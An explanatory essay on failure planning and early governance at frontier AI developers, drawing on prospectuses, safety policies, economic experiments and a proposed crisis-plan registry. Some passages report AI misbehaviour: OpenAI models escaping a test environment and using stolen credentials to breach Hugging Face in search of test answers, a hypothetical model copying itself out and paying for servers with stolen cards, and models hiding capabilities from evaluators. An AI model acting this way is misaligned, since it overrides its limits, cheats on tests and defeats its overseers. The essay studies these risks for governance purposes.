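# Should frontier AI developers plan for their own failure and build governance in from the start?

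## What counts as the failure of an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. The label "AGI-class" fits those that aim at, or come near, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Some researchers and policy writers argue that these companies should plan for their own collapse, or the collapse of something they depend on, and should settle who governs them before they become powerful. Others fear that focusing so much on failure will draw effort away from preventing it, or give the companies an excuse to keep racing.

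The proposal has two independent parts. Planning for failure means deciding in advance what happens to the models, customers and staff if the company cannot continue. Setting up governance early means writing down who chooses the directors, and what those directors must weigh, while the company is still small enough that nobody gives up much by agreeing. People tend to treat the two as one because both address the worry that whoever holds the most power in a crisis will make every decision left until then.

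### What a developer owns and owes

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Customers of the leading closed models never hold the weights. They send requests to servers the developer controls, and the developer can filter those requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief with a copy of the weights would avoid all these controls. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind treats theft as a serious risk for this reason, and Anthropic tests versions of its models without their safety training, on the assumption that a thief could remove it. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. Custody of the weights therefore matters even in a failure where no model misbehaves, because someone must keep guarding them after the company stops working normally. Under its 2025 policy,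 Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security and adjacent tasks, so guarding the weights depends on the company being able to pay its staff.

Developers must also book computing capacity years before they know how much of it customers will use. The accounts Anthropic published in the weeks before it listed its shares in November 2026 show commitments of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would roughly cover the payments due within twelve months, and covering the full commitment would take about thirteen years. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments, according to The National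 Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

None of this means that Anthropic is about to go out of business. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before a share sale and private placement that together raised $107.3 billion. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic had spent very little of the money it had raised. The commitments are a bet that revenue will keep growing fast, as it has so far.

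More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Many build the models into their own products, so an interruption at Anthropic stops those products too. A node is any single lab, supplier, data centre or testing contractor that other parts of the AI system depend on in this way. Anthropic is a node for its customers, as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is for Anthropic.

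Safety teams draw on the same computing power, money and skilled people as product teams. By its own count, Anthropic devoted 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work in one sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Public commitments are harder to assess. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to train and release systems, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The prospectus is firmer evidence than a promise, since it discloses that the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as making clear that Anthropic will not slow the frontier by itself,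 and that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it expects the whole industry to move together.

All this is a reason to ask about the failure of a developer and not only of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulators should look at the company because many of the risks come from its activities as a whole, such as how it handles secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by insiders. They had working companies in mind, but their argument applies at least as strongly to a company in trouble.

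### Four kinds of failure

1. Financial failure: the developer cannot pay what it owes. For example, a company that charges customers by use but owes fixed sums for computing finds that demand has grown too slowly, and defaults on its loans.
2. Institutional failure: the board, or the controls that should hold the company to its mission, break down. For example, founders and employees combine their votes to overrule independent trustees who object to a dangerous release.
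3. Safety failure: the developer's system causes serious harm or escapes control. For example, a state-backed hacking group turns a developer's coding tool against dozens of organisations and breaks into some of them.
4. Political failure: a state restricts the developer or seizes it. For example, a government orders a company to withdraw its best model, and the company complies the same evening.

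NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic disclosed the risk in the financial example to investors. The hacking example resembles a real case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

Institutional failure is the hardest of the four to recognise. A company can go on selling a good product for years after the controls meant to keep it to its mission have stopped working, with no event such as a missed payment to date the failure. People may also disagree about whether anything failed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but Mowshowitz finds that the company's founders and employees acting together can overrule it. If they ever do, they will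 presumably say, perhaps correctly, that the trustees were wrong.

Anthropic faced two versions of political failure within four months. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted military use of the company's models. *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use the software without the company's consent. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its tools, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk but did not carry out the threat of compulsion (RANE, *Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban Puts U.S. AI Lead at Risk*, 2026). He first said the label would bar every military contractor from all business with the company, which could have been ruinous. In *Where things stand with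 the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the formal letter far more narrowly, as covering only the use of the models within military contracts, and announced a court challenge.

The second episode did take models off the market. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, in a notice that the blogger Willison (2026) passed on. In both episodes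 the company was solvent and its board intact. Outright seizure of a frontier developer remains hypothetical.

### How one failure leads to another

The June shutdown began with a suspected safety weakness. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and thought the demonstration it had seen was minor. Whether or not Anthropic was right, the government went from doubting a safeguard to issuing an order within days or weeks, and the order cut off paying customers within hours. If the order had lasted a year, a company with usage-based revenue and fixed bills would also have had a financial problem.

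A developer's failure can start with an incident at another company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A large enough safety failure could therefore bankrupt the developer that caused it and leave the victims with little compensation.

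Financial trouble can also weaken safety. A developer short of cash might cut safety research and security staff, since neither brings in revenue directly. This is a guess from incentives, because no frontier developer of this size has yet run out of money. Delaying a release for safety can also strain a developer's finances. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. If it held a model back for a year on safety grounds, it would still have to pay for computing. Its board would then come under pressure to release the model, making an institutional failure more likely.

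Most of these paths come from the risk section of a share prospectus, where lawyers try to list everything that could go wrong. They are plausible, but a prospectus doesn't indicate how likely each one is.

### Prevention, preparedness and recovery

Prevention means measures that lower the chance of a failure. Preparedness means measures taken beforehand that reduce the harm if a failure happens anyway. Recovery is the work afterward of restoring or replacing what stopped and finding out why it did.

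If the risk is theft of a dangerous model's weights, prevention includes encryption and strict access controls. Preparedness includes agreeing in advance whom to warn and holding exercises in which the company, its cloud providers and the authorities practise their roles. Recovery would include tracing how the thief got in and rebuilding the security system, but getting the weights back would achieve little because the thief can keep a copy. Some AI failures may allow very little recovery, and people who disagree about how much to spend on preparedness often disagree about how common such failures would be.

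A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under most of these policies, the developer names a capability threshold, tests whether a model is near it, and applies stronger safeguards if it is. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back.

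In Anthropic's 2025 version, for example, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed protection against persistent attempts at misuse, and its weights needed strong protection against theft by non-state attackers. If the company could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, it treated the model as though it had.

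At the end of 2025, METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies it reviewed and security measures for model weights in eleven. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Companies revise their policies often, so these counts may have changed since. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with such a policy.

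The twelve policies deal almost entirely with safety failure, one of the four kinds of failure. All of them have some provision for accountability, which bears on institutional failure, but a rule that sends hard cases to the board depends on how well the board works. None of the nine common elements METR lists concerns a developer running out of money or being shut down by a state.

Even developers' safety policies emphasize prevention. Despite its name, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is mostly prevention in the sense used above. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the policies contain clear internal triggers but almost nothing on how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together once prevention had failed. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a developer's systems but cannot improve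 itself further. The policies give no shared answer on whether that is an emergency or who decides. Both Mengesha and the companies give recovery even less attention.

### Where people disagree

Those who want developers both to plan for failure and to build governance in from the start think some failures will happen whatever developers do, and that a company will not accept real limits on itself once it is rich and powerful. They want plans for an orderly end, such as the resolution plans that banks write while they are healthy. They also want the charter to protect the company's mission from the start, for instance through a trust or the legal form of a public benefit corporation.

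Others accept preparedness but oppose fixing governance early, because they think nobody yet knows enough to do it well. Rules about AI do age quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI released o1-mini in the month the bill was vetoed. This small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Mengesha favours designs with built-in review over a fixed institutional architecture, but is discussing a proposed public registry of crisis plans, not company charters. A rule about who elects directors may not age as quickly as a statutory threshold, so the bill is weaker evidence against early charters than against early technical rules.

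A more hostile view is that stressing failure does harm. It might weaken prevention efforts, falsely reassure the public, or create moral hazard, which means taking more risk because others will absorb part of the loss. Mengesha partly agrees, warning that companies could mistake a filed plan for real readiness. He also holds that prevention should still come first where human survival is at stake.

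Finally, some people think the only adequate plan is to stop building. They argue that if the worst safety failure would be irreversible, a plan for its aftermath would be useless. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Amodei's appeal of September 2026 asked only for a slowdown that might give safety research an extra year or two. A halt would also need a plan, because trained weights would still need guarding and companies would owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity they could no longer use for its main purpose.

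## The case for assuming that prevention will sometimes fail

Safeguards that almost always work will still fail if they are tested often enough. Mengesha argues that even prevention that is 99 per cent reliable is unlikely to contain everything in a system where companies, software and people depend on one another. Suppose that 100 times a year a model might escape or someone might use it to cause serious harm, and that safeguards have a 99 per cent chance of holding each time. If these occasions are independent, the chance of a year without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Safeguards that hold 99.9 per cent of the time raise that chance to about 90 per cent, but the chance of ten such years without a failure is still only about 37 per cent. The figure of 100 is invented. Nobody knows the real number, but it presumably grows as more people use the models for more things.

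Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an attacker looks for the weak point. Collman, Rogero and Brewer note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a defender who covers 99 per cent of the ways in may stop only 1 per cent of determined attacks.

In 2026 two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that they found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

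The victim's readiness limited the damage, as advocates of preparedness would expect. But OpenAI could also have caught the problem earlier. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff who receive such an alert must now pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

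People inside the leading companies increasingly accept that prevention is not enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 2025 edition had three areas, which covered assessing, building and controlling AI systems. The new edition adds a fourth, the resilience of society, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction have shown the limits of prevention. Prevention is limited largely regardless of how careful any single lab is, because models whose weights anyone can download are, by the agenda's estimate, only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The agenda also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent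 incidents, which is a reason to use those methods as well as to prepare for their failure.

Mengesha argues that extra effort might do the most good in joint response, which developers have neglected so badly compared with prevention that even a little work could achieve a lot. This holds only if preparedness doesn't distract people too much from prevention. He doesn't think the world spends too much on prevention, and he expects more of it to help.

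*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper on China's emergency system, independently supports his description of the imbalance. It compares frontier safety policies with the four phases of that system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) and finds that they closely match the first two.

### Who pays for readiness

Mengesha attributes the neglect to economic incentives. A developer that keeps a crisis team on standby, or narrows a product so that others can cope if it fails, pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to banks, hospitals, cloud companies and rival developers. Economists call this kind of preparation a public good, and expect people to contribute too little to it because they can enjoy what others pay for.

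To show how badly this can go, Mengesha cites an experiment from climate economics. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, report on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pot. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and ten more cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid all ten members €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the pot fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. (A separate €20 ensured that nobody went home out of pocket.)

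The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, so a typical group needed all 100 of its cheap chips and about 50 expensive ones. The versions differed in how much the students knew about the threshold. Some groups knew it was exactly 150, while others knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had paid. Before paying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. The whole group could see these pledges, which were not binding.

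The width of the range determines whether a selfish player should buy an expensive chip. The chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, a net cost of €0.95. If everyone else pays a full share, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by one divided by the width. With a range of 145 to 155 that is one in ten, and a tenth of €15 is €1.50, so the player buys. With a range of 140 to 160 it is one in twenty, worth €0.75, and the player keeps the money, even though the chip would be worth €8 to the group as a whole. In general, cooperation can sustain itself only if

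width of the range ≤ loss ÷ (cost of a chip − its return to the buyer)

which here is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The students' behaviour changed where the formula said it would.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average chips per group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 (the rest had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
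| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

The top and bottom rows come from an earlier study by the same pair, so the two papers are not fully independent. In the earlier study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), which involved 400 students, cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain, but not when only its consequences were. When students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. Mengesha therefore overstates the finding when he writes that either kind of uncertainty makes cooperation collapse.

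This matters for AI, where people disagree about both where the danger begins and how bad it would be. The experimental evidence suggests that disagreement about severity need not prevent cooperation. But everyone in the game knew that even the smallest loss was well worth avoiding. Some people in AI think the worst outcomes won't happen at all, and the experiment did not test a group that included such people.

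In a later study, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a ten-round game with 750 people in groups of five. When reaching the expected threshold took about half of a group's money, all the groups that knew the threshold reached it, as did 80 per cent of those that knew only a wide range. When it took three quarters, 64 per cent of the groups that knew the threshold reached it, compared with 28 per cent of those that knew only the range. Uncertainty therefore did less damage when the threshold took a smaller share of the money, but knowing the threshold did not guarantee success when it took a larger share.

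Some of their groups learned halfway through that the threshold was probably higher than they had thought. They paid much more in the remaining rounds, but only 28 to 36 per cent reached the new expected threshold, which was not significantly better than groups that had faced the higher range from the start. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a first serious AI accident will get everyone to cooperate in time. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

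### What carries over to AI developers

The students had equal money and identical payoffs, and none of them gained when another held back. Frontier developers have very unequal resources, and a company that delays a model may lose customers to its rivals. But there are only a few developers, they deal with each other year after year, and governments can punish them. Some of these differences should make cooperation easier than in the laboratory and others should make it harder, but nobody has measured the net effect.

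A more basic mismatch is that players could spend their chips only on preventing the €15 loss, not on reducing it once it came, so the experiments can't show that companies will neglect preparedness. They suggest that companies will spend too little on prevention when nobody knows where the danger lies. That would make failures more likely and preparedness more valuable, but Mengesha's claim that developers will also spend too little on preparedness still rests on the economic reasoning about public goods.

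The students' pledges cast doubt on Mengesha's suggestion that transparency, without legal commitment, may be enough to improve coordination substantially. The students saw one another's pledges before paying, yet at the widest range 82 per cent gave less than they had promised. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that such cases need enforcement, and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Based on the game's numbers, a fine of just over €0.20 for each expensive chip withheld would have made full payment worthwhile in the 140 to 160 version, provided the others paid too. At the widest range, the fine would have had to exceed €0.80.

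Sharing plans should work better where nobody gains by breaking them. When the threshold was known, almost every student kept the pledge. Much of a crisis plan also gives nobody a reason to break it: whom to call, what counts as an emergency, which company can identify a stolen model. But a company could gain by breaking a promise to switch off a profitable product, so that promise needs some means of holding the company to it.

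### A registry of crisis plans

Under Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry, participants would share their plans with others and face penalties for failing to follow them. A public authority would run the registry. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would take part, so nobody would first have to decide which labs are systemically important.

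In his example, a copy of a model that cannot improve itself has escaped. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write up the scenario and the expected harms, and add it to a library of technical, economic, security and mixed cases. The panel might specify that the copy is running on rented servers and paying for them with stolen card numbers.

Each organisation would then file a dated plan in a standard form, stating what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. In this invented case, the developer writes that if it confirms an escape, it will tell the authority within an hour and send cloud companies a way to recognise the copy, and that it has twelve engineers on call. The cloud company writes that it will shut down the servers within a day of receiving a court order. A government cyber agency writes that it will hold a call within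 four hours of hearing from a developer.

Reviewers at the registry would compare the filings. Each plan is sensible by itself, but under all three the copy could run for weeks. The cloud company is waiting for a court order that no agency has agreed to seek. Everyone is waiting for the developer to confirm the escape, which could take a long time. The developer and the agency are also counting on the same small firm of forensic specialists. The reviewers might suggest that the agency draft its court application now, and that the developer report any suspected escape it cannot rule out within two hours. An exercise would test the revised plans, and lessons from it or from a real incident would go back into the library. The authority could publish the scenarios but share the filings only among the participants, since they could help an attacker.

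Good plans might earn a company lighter regulation, publicly funded computing or eligibility for government contracts. Weak ones could bring more audits and higher capital requirements. A company might also post a bond, or take out an insurance instrument, that it forfeits if it fails to act when its own trigger occurs. Suppose a company has posted a $50 million bond, and logs later show that staff saw an alarm on Monday, could not rule out an escape that afternoon, and told nobody until Thursday. The company would lose the bond under the revised plan, but under the original wording it could argue that it had confirmed nothing before Thursday, and might keep the money.

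The penalty's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the trigger is written, and the company writes it. Mengesha recognises this, and lists vague filings and plans that nobody has the means or intention to carry out as likely problems. He also fears that companies might persuade the authority to leave out awkward scenarios, or that officials might add scenarios to expand their own remit. He doesn't say how large the bonds should be. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $50 million in about six and a half hours.

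He thinks a minimal version could start with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the filings and regular exercises. It might begin in one country, between Britain and the United States, or among a group of labs. This version is easier to set up, but a registry without bonds is close to the system of pledges that failed in the laboratory. It could still handle the tasks where everyone's interests align.

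Other fields offer some encouragement. The International Health Regulations require countries to escalate warning signs of disease within set times, and nuclear agencies grade accidents on a common scale so that people in different countries understand one another quickly. Mengesha admits that AI is a harder case because its accidents don't fall into neat categories, a crisis may move faster, and the older arrangements grew out of decades of practice and real disasters. Even under the health regulations, countries have less capacity to respond than they have formally promised.

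### Why developers would resist

A written trigger limits a company's flexibility. According to Mengesha, companies benefit from ambiguity when they bargain with regulators and competitors, and stating in a filing exactly when they would stop selling a model exposes how they trade safety against revenue. Developers also earn more by being first to market than by helping everyone absorb a shock.

Working out sensible triggers is expensive. If a trigger goes off too often, people stop believing it and press for a weaker one, but if it is too insensitive, harm builds up unnoticed. Someone must then keep the indicators current, and without steady funding that work tends to shrink to occasional checks that warn nobody. Companies will also resist rules they think their competitors can escape.

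Anthropic has published a conditional commitment, saying that it could lower its required safeguards if another company passed the same capability threshold without them. Mengesha notes that this has the open, if-then form he wants but relaxes a commitment instead of reducing the harm from a failure, so the example is not very reassuring.

### Confidence that nobody has put a number on

Collman and colleagues share this doubt about prevention but reach a different conclusion. They reviewed the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had made public by early 2025. They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield, where a company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it can't detect yet. In their frameworks, the companies attempt the first task and some briefly address the second, but they make almost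 no provision for undetected dangers.

The criticism is partly technical. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't prove that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to draw the capability out or the model may have hidden it. The frameworks make little allowance for such false negatives. None of them states how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place, or sets out a process for estimating that risk. Collman and colleagues infer that the companies are treating any risks their frameworks leave out as negligible, though the companies haven't shown that they are.

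Anthropic's treatment of persuasion is one example. The company acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the risk was not well enough understood. In the same document, it promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. These positions are hard to reconcile, because it is difficult for a company to judge that a threat is small if it doesn't understand the threat.

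Anthropic has dropped a promise that bears more directly on a developer's failure. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. The 2025 version still committed it to pausing if its safeguards were not ready, but not to planning for a pause. Given the size of Anthropic's computing bills, the earlier promise would now be expensive to keep. Collman and colleagues found no other provision of its kind in any of the five frameworks.

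The evidence has limits. A company may leave a number out of a public document because its lawyers object, rather than because its engineers are confident. The documents are also old by the field's standards, and executives now talk differently. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

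Collman and colleagues want developers to publish their estimates of total risk, even if these are guesses, and to stop if the estimates are too high. They expect that developers who estimated the risk honestly would have to stop. Mengesha doubts that people will ever agree on the probabilities, and instead asks developers to disclose what they would do if things went wrong. His approach is more practical when someone can still respond after a failure. But Collman and colleagues mainly worry about human extinction, where even a well-coordinated response would come too late.

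### What developers and governments have done

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. According to the article, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), they think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected something major within six to twelve months.

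*AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, published by NDTV, reports that OpenAI confirmed it holds preparedness exercises but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement is consistent with the exercises, since a company can reasonably rehearse for something it thinks unlikely. The subject of the exercises is more telling. Ya Libnan describes planning for a public and political revolt, with most of the effort going into educating members of Congress, whose laws the companies hope to influence after a disaster. If that is accurate, the companies are preparing to protect themselves from the reaction to a failure, which is a different task from restoring a water supply. However, the account relies on unnamed insiders, and the companies may well run other, unreported exercises.

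Government and industry have at least begun to hold joint exercises. In June 2024 the US government's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative brought together more than 50 experts, including officials from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, for a four-hour simulation of an AI incident, in which they practised sharing information between government and industry (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The organisers did not disclose the scenario, but researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have published an after-action report on their own "Day After" exercises, which were built around a robot insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*).

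Legislators have concentrated on reporting. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to making a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

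These rules give governments information they might otherwise never receive, and the Californian one requires a developer to think about its response in advance. They do not make a developer, a cloud company and a power network compare plans before an emergency, which is the gap Mengesha wants to close. California's definition of a critical incident also depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. A developer also can't report an incident that it hasn't recognised as its own, as happened with the break-in at Hugging Face.

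## Governance fixed at the founding: the argument, the designs and the record

A plan to switch off a profitable model needs someone with the authority to carry it out whom the company cannot simply replace for trying. Rules adopted at the founding could specify who that is.

### The case for binding a company early

A company can adopt limits on itself more easily at its founding than later, because its founders hold most of the votes and have few other people to consult. A rule that might one day cost them billions costs almost nothing at that stage, and later investors can read it and offer less for the shares if they dislike it. Ten years on, the same rule would take something away from investors who have paid for growth, employees who hope to sell their shares, and governments that may have come to rely on the models. Any of these groups might be strong enough to block a new limit, and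 the founders may no longer want one.

Governance fixed at the founding is usually compared to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* retells the story in a history of Anthropic's safety policy. The crew matter as much as the rope, because Ulysses could have untied a knot he held himself. Founders who can rewrite their company's rules alone can likewise release themselves from those rules.

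In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer who takes companies public advises founders to write control into the charter before selling the first public share, and to accept whatever price results. This gives the early-binding argument some support on timing. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to add such control seven years late and are now in court in Delaware. However, the advice is for founders who want to keep power, whereas the early-binding argument is that they should give some up. Investors can price either kind of rule, but a rule that limits founders also requires founders who are willing to be worse off under it.

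Advocates of early governance also argue that a crisis leaves no time to design rules, and OpenAI supplied an example in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, set out no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level. The company meant to write them before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it concluded that its Astra model might have critical capabilities in hacking. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company improvised by slowing some training, isolating its test environments and adding monitoring while it worked on the missing rules. Those measures may have been sensible, but the people choosing them already had a finished or nearly finished product to sell, which is the situation early rules are supposed to avoid.

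### The case for leaving rules open to change

Founders who fix governance at the start do so when they know least about the conditions it will face. In 2019 OpenAI capped investors' returns, initially at 100 times their investment, so that a nonprofit would receive the rest if AGI proved enormously profitable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but did not make sense with many developers. Altman had an interest in saying so because he had a company to finance. Still, several companies were at the frontier by then, and a cap on only one of them would have done little to share the whole industry's profits.

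Early rules can also give power to people whom nobody can correct. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members were hard to remove and could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever. American states later sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in a dispute over the brand's politics. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed nobody would copy it. According to Fortune, OpenAI's original structure had the same flaw.

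Much of this objection is about harm to investors, and someone worried about dangerous AI may reply that a guardian has to be able to cost investors money to do its job. The part about accountability is harder to dismiss, because a guardian can also be wrong about safety, as can a founder. Meta, whose founder controls its votes, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings.

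For these reasons some people would rather adopt a process than a set of rules. Mengesha's preference for built-in review in crisis plans also fits company charters. But whoever is most powerful at the time of a review will have the most say in it, which early binding was meant to prevent.

A charter can partly solve this problem by leaving the content of the safety rules open and fixing only who must agree to change them. For example, it could let a developer change any of its safety thresholds, but only with the consent of five trustees who own no shares. The founders then don't have to foresee what models will be able to do in ten years, only that shareholders and executives will be under pressure, which is a safe prediction. This works only if the trustees are independent of the people who want the change and those people can't bypass them.

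### Who can stop what

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They could dismiss the chief executive, and they chose their own successors, so neither investors nor employees could vote them out.

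In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself would decide whether a project met these conditions, and no outsider can force it to decide that one does.

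Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In practice, this legal structure permits directors to put safety ahead of profit more than it requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests properly, which excludes the people a dangerous model might hurt.

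The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to supply the pressure that the legal form lacks. Anthropic created it in 2023, two years after the company's founding. The company says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The five trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect their own successors. They hold a special share, Class T, which at first let them elect one of five directors, and later two and then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under the S-1, the Trust elects and can remove a majority of the authorised board.

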